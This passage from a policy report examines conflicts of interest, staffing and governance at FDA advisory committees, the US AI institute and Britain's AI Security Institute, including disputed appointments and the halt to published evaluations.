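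According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), an official announced at the first meeting that every member complied with the ethics laws and that the agency had issued no conflict-of-interest waivers. This offers limited reassurance, because a discussion of generative AI in all medical devices affects so many companies that few members' holdings would disqualify them. The same members might need waivers if the committee reviewed Halden's chatbot.

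### Whether ties change votes

The best-known study of FDA votes is by the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter and co-wrote the study of patient representatives. Pham-Kanter (2014) collected 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast on 1,168 questions at drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to estimate how members' reported financial interests were related to their votes for or against the sponsor, the company seeking approval.

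She reported the results as odds ratios. The table's last column converts them to percentages, assuming that a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |

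If having ties only to the sponsor made no difference, a gap as large as the one she found would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The gap for members with ties to several firms could easily be due to chance.

One explanation for the contrast is that members with several clients don't depend on any one of them, and a drug that helps one client may hurt another. Another is that these members are leading specialists whom many companies want to hire, so they have little to gain from pleasing one. In either case, a rule that only counts ties would exclude the wrong people, because it would treat an expert who advises five competing firms as more conflicted than one who advises only the sponsor.

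Later studies have not settled how large the effect is. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between financial conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict. Using a broader measure, it found that members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' votes were more strongly related to their expertise than to their financial conflicts.

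Peter Lurie has studied advisers' conflicts of interest from both outside and inside the FDA. In 2006, while at the advocacy group Public Citizen, he and his colleagues published *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, which covered 221 advisory meetings on drugs between 2001 and 2004. They found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how advisers voted, but excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any meeting.

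He later worked at the FDA, where he could see its unpublished authorisations for appearance issues. He and his colleagues found no link between those issues and votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014. In testimony for CSPI (2024), the consumer group he then led, he called the result reassuring but warned that the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of supporting the product. Companies often pay for patients to travel to these meetings, and they invite patients whom the drug has helped. The money therefore changed which patients the committee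 heard, though it may not have changed what anyone said.

### Payments after the vote

A company can also reward an adviser after the vote. Science (2018) investigated payments to 107 doctors who had served on drug committees. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from makers of drugs they had voted to approve, according to *FDA advisory committees filled with ‘pay-later conflicts of interest’* (Becker's Hospital Review). Twenty-six of them received more than $100,000, and seven more than $1 million. Among the highest earners, 94% of the money came from companies whose drugs they had reviewed or from those companies' competitors.

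Medical Xpress' *Study finds FDA dermatology advisors receive payments following drug approvals* (2019) describes the same pattern among dermatologists. The FDA asks advisers to disclose prospective employers but not payments they expect to receive, according to BioSpace's *Investigation examines Big Pharma payments to FDA advisers*.

These figures don't show that any adviser sold a vote, although they look bad. Companies need leading researchers to run their trials, so a leading cancer researcher will probably receive industry grants however she votes. To detect a reward for favorable votes, a study would have to compare advisers who voted for a drug with equally prominent advisers who voted against it, and see whether the first group later received more from the drug's maker.

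The studies of earlier ties have a similar problem. A company may choose advisers who already believe in its drug and would probably vote for it without being paid. Researchers can't test this by assigning ties at random. The studies also leave out members the FDA recused, who may have had the largest conflicts, and they can't measure how much one member sways the others during the discussion. They also don't show which votes were mistaken, since an expert who worked on a trial may favour a drug because she knows it works.

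The evidence supports a narrower rule than excluding everyone who has taken industry money. The FDA should be strictest with people whose only client is the sponsor, especially those on the sponsor's advisory board.

### Fees, pay and shares inside the FDA

The FDA's own reviewers can't take consulting fees from the companies whose products they assess, but those companies help pay their salaries through fees to the agency. Congress created fees for drug applications in 1992 and for devices in 2002. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug with clinical data and about $541,000 to submit a high-risk device. Fees cover close to half of the FDA's budget and a larger share of drug review.

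A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its product, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. But the FDA negotiates the fees with industry groups every five years, and in return promises to finish most reviews by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. The FDA disputed the paper's data. Even if the effect is smaller than the paper estimated, companies have an influence over how fast the agency works that patients don't have.

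In return, the FDA gets far more reviewers than Congress would probably pay for. It can also pay them more than most agencies can. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets it skip the ordinary hiring competition when appointing outstanding scientific and technical staff to support medical product reviews. It can pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the General Schedule maximum. That is still less than a third of what an average Anthropic employee costs, but a doctor or engineer who wants to do public work may accept the difference. NHTSA and the US AI institute have no equivalent authority.

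The FDA is also stricter than most agencies about its staff's shares. Most of its scientific staff, and their spouses and minor children, may not own shares in a company that gets 10% or more of its sales from FDA-regulated products. The threshold makes sense for drug makers but fits AI poorly, because a large technology company could sell an important diagnostic system and still earn almost all its money elsewhere. The ban would not cover that company's shares, and a reviewer who owned them would face only the general conflict-of-interest law.

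### The 2025 dismissals and the state of device review

Over a weekend in mid-February 2025, the FDA dismissed about 700 to 1,000 probationary employees, according to press estimates, including more than 200 at its device centre. Some of those dismissed had worked on AI. Reuters reported that about 20 came from the office that reviews neurological devices, and that several of them had worked on Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Musk's cost-cutting team was behind the dismissals.

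About a week later the FDA asked roughly 300 people to return, including device reviewers and some who had handled Neuralink. As at NHTSA, no public evidence shows that Musk chose whom to dismiss. But Neuralink needed the FDA's approval for its trials, so its owner should have had no part in decisions about the agency's staff.

The dismissals made little sense as a way to save money, since industry fees paid for many of the device reviewers. AdvaMed, the device makers' main trade group, objected to the dismissals because its members wanted quick decisions, which require enough reviewers.

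The recall was only partial, and in March 2025 HHS announced a larger cut of about 3,500 full-time FDA staff. HHS said the cut would spare reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers rely on other people to arrange meetings, manage documents and screen advisers. States and other groups filed two lawsuits, which were still under way when GAO reported a year later.

Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, found the FDA still short-handed in November 2026, with more than a thousand vacancies. Its leadership has also been unstable. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation about six months later. Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, reported on 1 December that Sara Brenner, a doctor, would take over.

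By late 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. It has responded partly by reviewing less. In January 2026 it loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps doctors make decisions, so more of them can be sold without its review. It also lets companies get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device, so neither side has to handle a new application for each update. This is sensible for software that changes often, but reviewers have to judge in advance which changes are safe, which takes more skill than checking a finished product.

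### The Coalition for Health AI

The FDA was worried about a shortage of AI reviewers before the cuts, and some officials hoped that private laboratories could help. In late 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test medical AI before hospitals bought it. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs across the country, so that they could test products on different kinds of patients.

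Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health technology policy at HHS, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran digital health at the FDA, joined the group's board as nonvoting members. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, also told the group he supported its efforts, according to Reader (2024).

Start-ups and their investors objected almost immediately. Google and Microsoft were members and also sold or planned to sell medical AI, so a start-up might have to submit its product to a lab shaped by its competitors. Republicans in Congress took up the complaint. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said at a hearing in May 2024 that the plan showed signs of an "attempt at regulatory capture". In a June letter, Republicans warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to a group that did not guarantee small companies a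 role in its governance.

Both officials left the board in July 2024. Tripathi said he was leaving because of a new job at HHS, and the FDA said it no longer needed to take part at that level. Neither mentioned the letter. In a later letter, House Republicans said they were "particularly troubled" by labs that would charge fees and be made up of competing companies, according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

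The coalition replied that its work was voluntary and did not replace regulation. Anderson said that it had met officials at their request, and that its doctors, nurses and start-up founders had expertise the government needed. The coalition did lack legal power, and its two federal board members couldn't vote. But a voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy anything that hasn't passed it, and the officials' presence on the board made that more likely.

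The labs never became a national network. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the coalition abandoned the idea in early 2025 but didn't announce this until June. Anderson, who now describes the labs as a mistake, said they ended because hospitals cared more about monitoring AI after they had bought it, not because of the political objections.

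The Trump administration attacked the coalition anyway. In October 2025 Makary and HHS's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, wrote that the coalition's ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of giving impartial guidance. O'Neill also called the coalition a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, then left.

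The complaint about competitors was strong. The remedy suggested earlier for AI auditors, a neutral body that assigns and pays them, could have addressed it if the body had also barred labs from testing their own members' products. The complaint about the Biden administration was weaker, because working with one administration doesn't make a hospital group unable to judge software. The critics won without proposing another way to check products before sale. The FDA now has fewer staff than when the coalition offered to help, and hospitals mostly have to do their own testing of AI products that the agency doesn't review.

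### The 2025 limit on industry members

On 17 April 2025, soon after Makary became commissioner, FDA announced that, "where statutorily allowed", it would no longer let employees of companies it regulates serve as official members of its advisory committees. They could still attend meetings like anyone else. The agency also said it would give patients and caregivers a larger role.

Makary argued that public trust was low and that the FDA should work with industry but evaluate its products independently. In an interview, he said he had been shocked to learn that drug company employees sat on the committees. Many people would share his reaction. The FDA lost little technical knowledge under the policy, since companies could still present their data and answer questions.

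The policy also changed little. Industry members couldn't vote, and a 1997 law requires most drug committees to have one, as pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* pointed out. Kanter guessed that the FDA might remove them only from committees older than that law, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*. The law requires someone who represents the industry's interests, not necessarily a company employee, so the FDA could perhaps appoint a retired executive instead. The policy didn't affect voting members with grants or consulting fees, the group the voting studies examined.

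One expert called the FDA's pledge to cut conflicts of interest on its advisory committees "an announcement of nothing" (Karins and Osman, 2025, *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts*). Another researcher feared that the administration would use the pledge to bring in less qualified people who shared its views. The promise to patients also left room for conflicts of interest, because many patient representatives come from groups that drug companies fund.

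Later events gave the second critic some support. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said that by December 2025 the FDA had cancelled nearly all its committee meetings under the new administration. It had instead convened panels whose members had apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on the administration's favourite subjects. The FDA held five such expert panels in 2025. It says they are not advisory committees, so the law requiring advisory committees to be open and independent does not apply.

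In July 2026 a formal FDA committee considered peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its members included people who promote peptides, as Perrone (2026) had reported beforehand in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they work or are safe.

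Promoting a treatment doesn't automatically disqualify an adviser, but a doctor who earns money by prescribing peptides has a financial interest in the result. The vote was close enough that a few such members could have decided it. The 2025 policy would not have kept them out, because doctors can earn money by prescribing peptides without working for a company the FDA regulates.

On 30 September 2026 the FDA began a national search for new voting members and consumer representatives. It asked for scientists and doctors who can interpret complex data, in fields from cancer to medical devices (FDA, 2026). It will also need enough ethics staff to review the new members' disclosure forms.

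## The US AI institute: four disputes over who may lead or advise it

The FDA publishes financial waivers before its advisers meet, so outsiders can argue about a particular holding, but outsiders have learned about appointments at the US AI institute mostly from leaks and press releases. Since the Commerce Department founded the institute in November 2023, people have objected to its partners and leaders because of their ideas, donors and former employers, but have said little about their shareholdings.

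### RAND and the missing competition

In mid-December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, the institute's parent body, about research grants it was planning. According to a Politico report that VentureBeat quoted, they complained that NIST had not been open about the grants or announced a competition for them. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government.

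RAND had ties to a donor with strong views on AI and to an AI developer. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which funded the Horizon fellows, had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. He stepped down that December, which Anthropic said was to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

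The complaint about the donor alleges bias, and RAND's published work gives it limited support. In January 2024 RAND reported an experiment in which teams planned an imaginary biological attack. Teams with access to a language model produced no better plans than those with only the internet. A think tank trying to please a donor worried about AI catastrophes would have wanted a different result. The tie to Anthropic mattered more, because the institute was going to test Anthropic's models, but that tie ended around the time of the letter.

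The lawmakers were right about the process, whatever RAND's merits. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave NIST only 270 days to write guidelines for testing advanced models, but even a two-week competition with published criteria would have let others apply and shown why NIST preferred one bidder.

It isn't clear whether RAND ever received a grant. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to help with its guidelines, which made it less dependent on any single partner. NIST had invited applications before the lawmakers' letter arrived, so the letter probably didn't prompt the consortium.

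### Paul Christiano and effective altruism

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to the long-term future. Many people in both think advanced AI could destroy humanity. Critics object, as they did in the case of the Horizon fellows, that this concern distracts from present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

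VentureBeat relied on at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't say whether they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to resign or whether any of the threats were in writing. NIST has more than 3,000 employees, and the article doesn't show how many of them were angry. Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment. Some staff were probably unhappy, but the article is weak evidence of the "internal crisis" it describes.

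One source also said that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process, reportedly on the order of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. This separate complaint is about procedure and resembles the one about RAND.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, defended Christiano in the same article. He said Biden's order asked the institute to work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. He added on X that hiring someone quickly deserved celebration because the order's deadlines required speed.

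His support had limits. NIST's scientists were used to careful measurement, and the institute was trying to measure risks that were still hypothetical, so he understood why they were apprehensive. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists leave.

Raimondo went ahead on 16 April 2024 and named Christiano head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists his qualifications:

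- He ran the team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended.
- He helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.
- He founded the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and started the testing project there that became METR, which evaluates developers' models independently.

Very few people had done this kind of testing, so Christiano was an obvious candidate. Kaushik overstated the case slightly, because Christiano is a computer scientist, not a weapons expert. He could work out whether a model was hiding an ability or whether a test was too easy, but he would have needed colleagues to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work.

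He had made his views public, writing in 2023 that he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 22%. That forecast concerns a technology rather than any particular model, and it falls well short of the prejudgment that has disqualified officials who decide cases. A tester who worries about AI also has a good reason to test thoroughly, and other people can repeat the tests if he publishes his methods.

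The critics' better argument is about what the institute chooses to test. Someone who fears an AI takeover may spend most of its small budget on testing whether models can act on their own, and leave little for testing whether they discriminate. Even if every result were accurate, the programme as a whole could still reflect his priorities. Raimondo reduced this risk by appointing people with other backgrounds at the same time, including Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, who was to bring in the views of civil society groups.

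Like Matheny, Christiano had also been a trustee of Anthropic's trust, which he left in April 2024 to take the government job. The ethics rules apply much more readily to that tie than to a philosophy. The impartiality rule covers organisations that an official served as a trustee within the past year. It is debatable whether that would include Anthropic itself or only the trust, but staying out of Anthropic matters for a year would have been the cautious choice. The institute signed a testing agreement with the company in August 2024. The department's announcement doesn't mention any recusals, and none seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether he stayed out of that agreement or the tests that followed.

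By September 2026 he was advising the institute while sitting on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. Under Section 208, the foundation's financial interests count as his, so if he is a special government employee, he would need a waiver to advise on a test of OpenAI's models. This objection is much more specific than the one about effective altruism, but it has received far less attention.

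### Collin Burns and the quarrel with Anthropic

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the institute. He came almost straight from Anthropic, a company the institute tests. He had been on its technical staff since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as reported by MeriTalk. Before that he worked at OpenAI. He had also co-written two widely used tests of language models, which is useful experience for running a testing institute.

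Burns was out within days, and accounts of his departure differ. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell that it had selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. It thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not say why it had changed its mind. Both accounts could be true, since people spend much of their first week in a government job on paperwork.

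The government and Anthropic were in a bitter dispute. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and the two sides went to court.

Other parts of the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that his concerns helped reopen communication between the company and the White House.

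Burns may well have had a financial conflict. The published accounts contain no information on whether he owned Anthropic shares or what he did with any he had. If he had shares, he was in the same position as Ruth before the company went public, and would probably have needed a waiver or had to recuse himself from Anthropic matters. Even if he had none, the impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year. That would have been a serious limitation for a director, since only a few companies build the most advanced models.

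These would have been sensible reasons to choose someone else, but the department didn't give any of them. They were obvious from his CV, so an ethics official could have raised them weeks earlier. If the department's lawyers had thought in March that recusal from Anthropic matters would work, that judgment should still have held when he started, because his conflict hadn't changed.

Concern about bias doesn't explain the removal well either. The complaint was about where Burns had worked, and the reports don't cite anything he said for or against Anthropic, the Pentagon or any policy.

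Politics is the remaining explanation, and the administration's treatment of other people supports it. The administration gave David Sacks waivers to advise on AI while he kept hundreds of technology investments. It also invited managers from OpenAI and xAI to join the Tech Force while still employed by those companies. If the administration objected to ties to AI developers, it seems to have applied that objection most strictly to the one developer it was fighting.

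The White House had some reason not to put Burns in charge of judging Anthropic's products, since he had just left the company and the government was in a lawsuit with it. Presidents are also entitled to pick officials they trust. But a deputy could have handled Anthropic's tests for a year. Removing Burns altogether only makes sense if the White House thought his old job made him unfit to test other companies' models too, and it never argued that.

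The removal also made the institute's findings about Anthropic easier to doubt. If the institute criticised an Anthropic model now, the company could ask whether staff were afraid to say anything else. But in June 2026, during the dispute over foreign access to two of its models, Anthropic said the institute's researchers had praised its safeguards. If that is true, it is one piece of evidence that they were not afraid to reach a conclusion that helped a company out of favour.

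The effect on recruitment may last longer. People who leave a developer usually give up their unvested shares, and Anthropic went public seven months after Burns lost the government job. The next researcher in his position will have to consider that she could give up shares and then lose the job because of a dispute she had no part in.

### Chris Fall's three months

Chris Fall, by contrast, had managed a great deal of research but wasn't known for work on AI models. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and advised the White House on science and defence. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. It is reasonable to choose a director for management experience over AI expertise, as long as the staff have the technical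 skills.

Nobody seems to have publicly accused him of bias or a conflict of interest. He resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026 without giving a reason.

A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. That doesn't fit well with a spokesman's statement in April, which introduced Fall as the institute's next director, praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring, and did not mention a short stay. But Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace Fall, so the department had at least known for a while that he would leave.

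In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The evidence is much stronger for Burns. Fall may have been pushed out, left in frustration at what was happening to the institute, or finished a short assignment.

His case is still useful because it rules out the usual explanation for trouble, ties to industry. He had no recent employer for anyone to object to and had worked for this president before. If such ties had been the institute's main problem, his appointment should have solved it.

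### The halt to published evaluations

While Fall was director, the institute began to say much less publicly. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 5 May it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for security testing before release, which extended earlier arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). Later that month the details of the new agreements disappeared from its website. The Commerce Department never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

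On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the leading role in judging what advanced models can do in cyberspace. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring those abilities, and the head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the institute because of national security concerns.

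Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the institute was under orders to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let it publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help other researchers build better ones, and that the institute's work had shown US businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He accepted that the NSA should have a large role and wanted it to work with the institute.

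Some secrecy is reasonable. Criminals could use a report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards, and the company may need weeks to fix the problem. But the institute could publish how often the safeguards failed and withhold the method until the problem is fixed, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software. Classifying the whole result also protects the company from embarrassment. The NSA isn't a neutral judge of what to release, because it spies partly by exploiting software flaws that other people haven't found or fixed.

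The halt was only partial. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the institute had tested with its British counterpart. According to the assessment, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. This is a useful warning that doesn't give attackers instructions.

On 13 August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, cited reports that the institute had stopped publishing the part of its evaluations on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party messages. The Trump administration's own AI plan had called for the institute to study this and, as appropriate, publish the results. Khanna asked the department to justify, by 1 September, the reported halt, the blocked reports, the deleted agreements and the removal of both directors.

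Budd and Khanna belong to different parties and their main reasons for wanting publication differed, but neither asked for the institute to publish everything. The government had no obvious national security reason to withhold tests of Chinese propaganda. For American developers' models, the halt also stopped outsiders from comparing the institute's findings with the developers' own claims, which was the best available check on whether a director's ties or opinions had influenced the work. Outsiders now have little except the directors' CVs to judge the institute by.

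### More work, the same budget

In March 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to set up the institute. In November 2026 its allocation was still $10 million a year, although it had to test models from more companies and the models were far more capable. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, that budget would pay for about eight people.

The institute had other problems besides money. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when staff feared large cuts. Fortune (2025) quoted her saying that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. If she was right, the government had few alternatives when it began to move work elsewhere. In 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to look for security flaws and manage access to the most capable models, and the institute was not among the participants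 listed, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

Raman has been acting director since Fall left. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had run NIST for only three weeks when he took over the institute. The department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still didn't have one in November. An acting head with another full-time job can keep tests running, but he has little time to argue with the White House about what to publish.

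Some of the institute's supporters are companies it tests. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing, according to ABC News. A generous explanation is that developers benefit from a competent government tester, much as device makers wanted the FDA to keep its reviewers. A more sceptical one is that OpenAI would rather deal with an institute that relies on its cooperation than with a regulator that could block its products. Both are probably true to some extent. The support is not a reason to underfund the institute, but it would be more reassuring if the institute could also demand models that a company didn't want to submit.

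Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for Congress to make the institute a permanent part of NIST. A law could give the institute a fixed purpose and a duty to publish, and make it harder for one administration to shut it down. The law would not by itself provide a director or a larger budget.

### Reporting informally to the White House

On 8 November ABC News published an Associated Press report that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

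Like VentureBeat's article about Christiano, this one relied on two anonymous sources. Both were former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and wanted to protect staff who still worked there. The claim deserves more weight than VentureBeat's because it describes a particular instruction rather than the mood of a large agency. The White House also had a chance to deny it, but did not answer specific questions about the institute and instead issued a statement about its wider AI plans.

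Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would be run by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. After the Burns dispute, critics who feared softened findings could equally worry that the White House might want harsh findings about a company it disliked.

Supporters hope that closeness to the president will bring the institute more prominence and money. This is a serious argument because the institute has gained little from its distance. It is a small office within a standards agency in a large department, its budget hasn't grown since it started, and other agencies took over important testing work in June. A director who could speak to the president's advisers might have prevented some of that. Warnings about a dangerous model would also more quickly reach people who can act on them.

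But the institute could get those benefits through a formal reporting line, with a written record of who asks for a test and who sees the results. An informal line is worse because it leaves so little trace. If a White House aide asked a tester to drop a paragraph about a favoured company, Congress would have no document to request and the tester would have no rule to cite. Publishing results on a fixed schedule would provide some protection, but the institute has stopped doing that. The supporters' case would be much stronger if the new arrangement came with more money and a return to publishing, but neither had happened by November.

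### The Super Intelligence Force

The institute's latest name comes from a wider change in the government's vocabulary. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, dated 29 September 2026, directed the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

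Five days later, Trump announced on social media that he was creating a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's efforts, in his words, "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He said it would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

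Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). That is a wider range than the six companies that signed his safety accord. But he did not say what powers the task force would have or who would oversee it (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

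There has been little news of it since it began its 120 days of work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. In November the White House said Trump had formally established it, but the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies' promises under the accord.

A senior group like this could reduce the confusion about who is in charge. In June Axios reported that several White House offices were involved in AI policy and that Bessent had clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A coordinator with the president's backing could settle such disputes and decide which tests the NSA should run and which the institute should run.

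The Force can't replace the institute's knowledge, though. Clayton is a lawyer, Vance worked in venture capital and Bessent ran a hedge fund. They will need someone to tell them whether a developer's incident report is complete, and the institute's staff are among the few people in government who could. The Force would make good use of the institute if it asked for those judgments in writing and let the staff publish what isn't sensitive.

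Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks joined that council after leaving his White House post earlier in the year. If he helps write the report, readers will want to know which AI investments he still holds and whether he has received a new waiver.

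## Britain and the European Union: other ways to hire and vet

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, but Britain has since given its institute far more money and staff. The European Union (EU) began with a law, the AI Act, and then had to find people who could enforce it.

### A start-up inside a British ministry

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up in June 2023. Its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compares it to "great startups within government". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, Fortune (2025) reported.

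Several leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute came from companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left Google DeepMind to join. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

Technical staff get a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". In an advert copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, the top package is £145,000: £68,770 in salary and £76,230 in allowance. The allowance more than doubles pay at that level without changing the ordinary pay scale.

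That package is about $195,000, slightly less than the General Schedule maximum in Washington. The institute pays well for the British civil service, but no better than many US agencies could. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty".

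The AI Security Institute can choose from more people than a US agency can. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, but the institute hires people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors their visas. Security vetting narrows the choice for some posts. The research scientist in the advert needs a clearance that requires at least two years of living in Britain, so someone who has just moved there would not qualify.

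By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's May 2026 figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only technical staff.

Its funding has also grown. It started with £100 million, and The Star puts its government backing at £360 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These sums must cover several years, because the ABC News comparison with the US institute implies a budget of only about £60 million a year.

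The institute's leadership has had some turnover. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors. Leung gave up her full-time job in September for personal reasons but stayed as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That kept some of her knowledge available, whereas the US institute did not keep such access when it lost its directors. The British institute will also have to keep replacing junior staff if they treat the job as a short-term posting.

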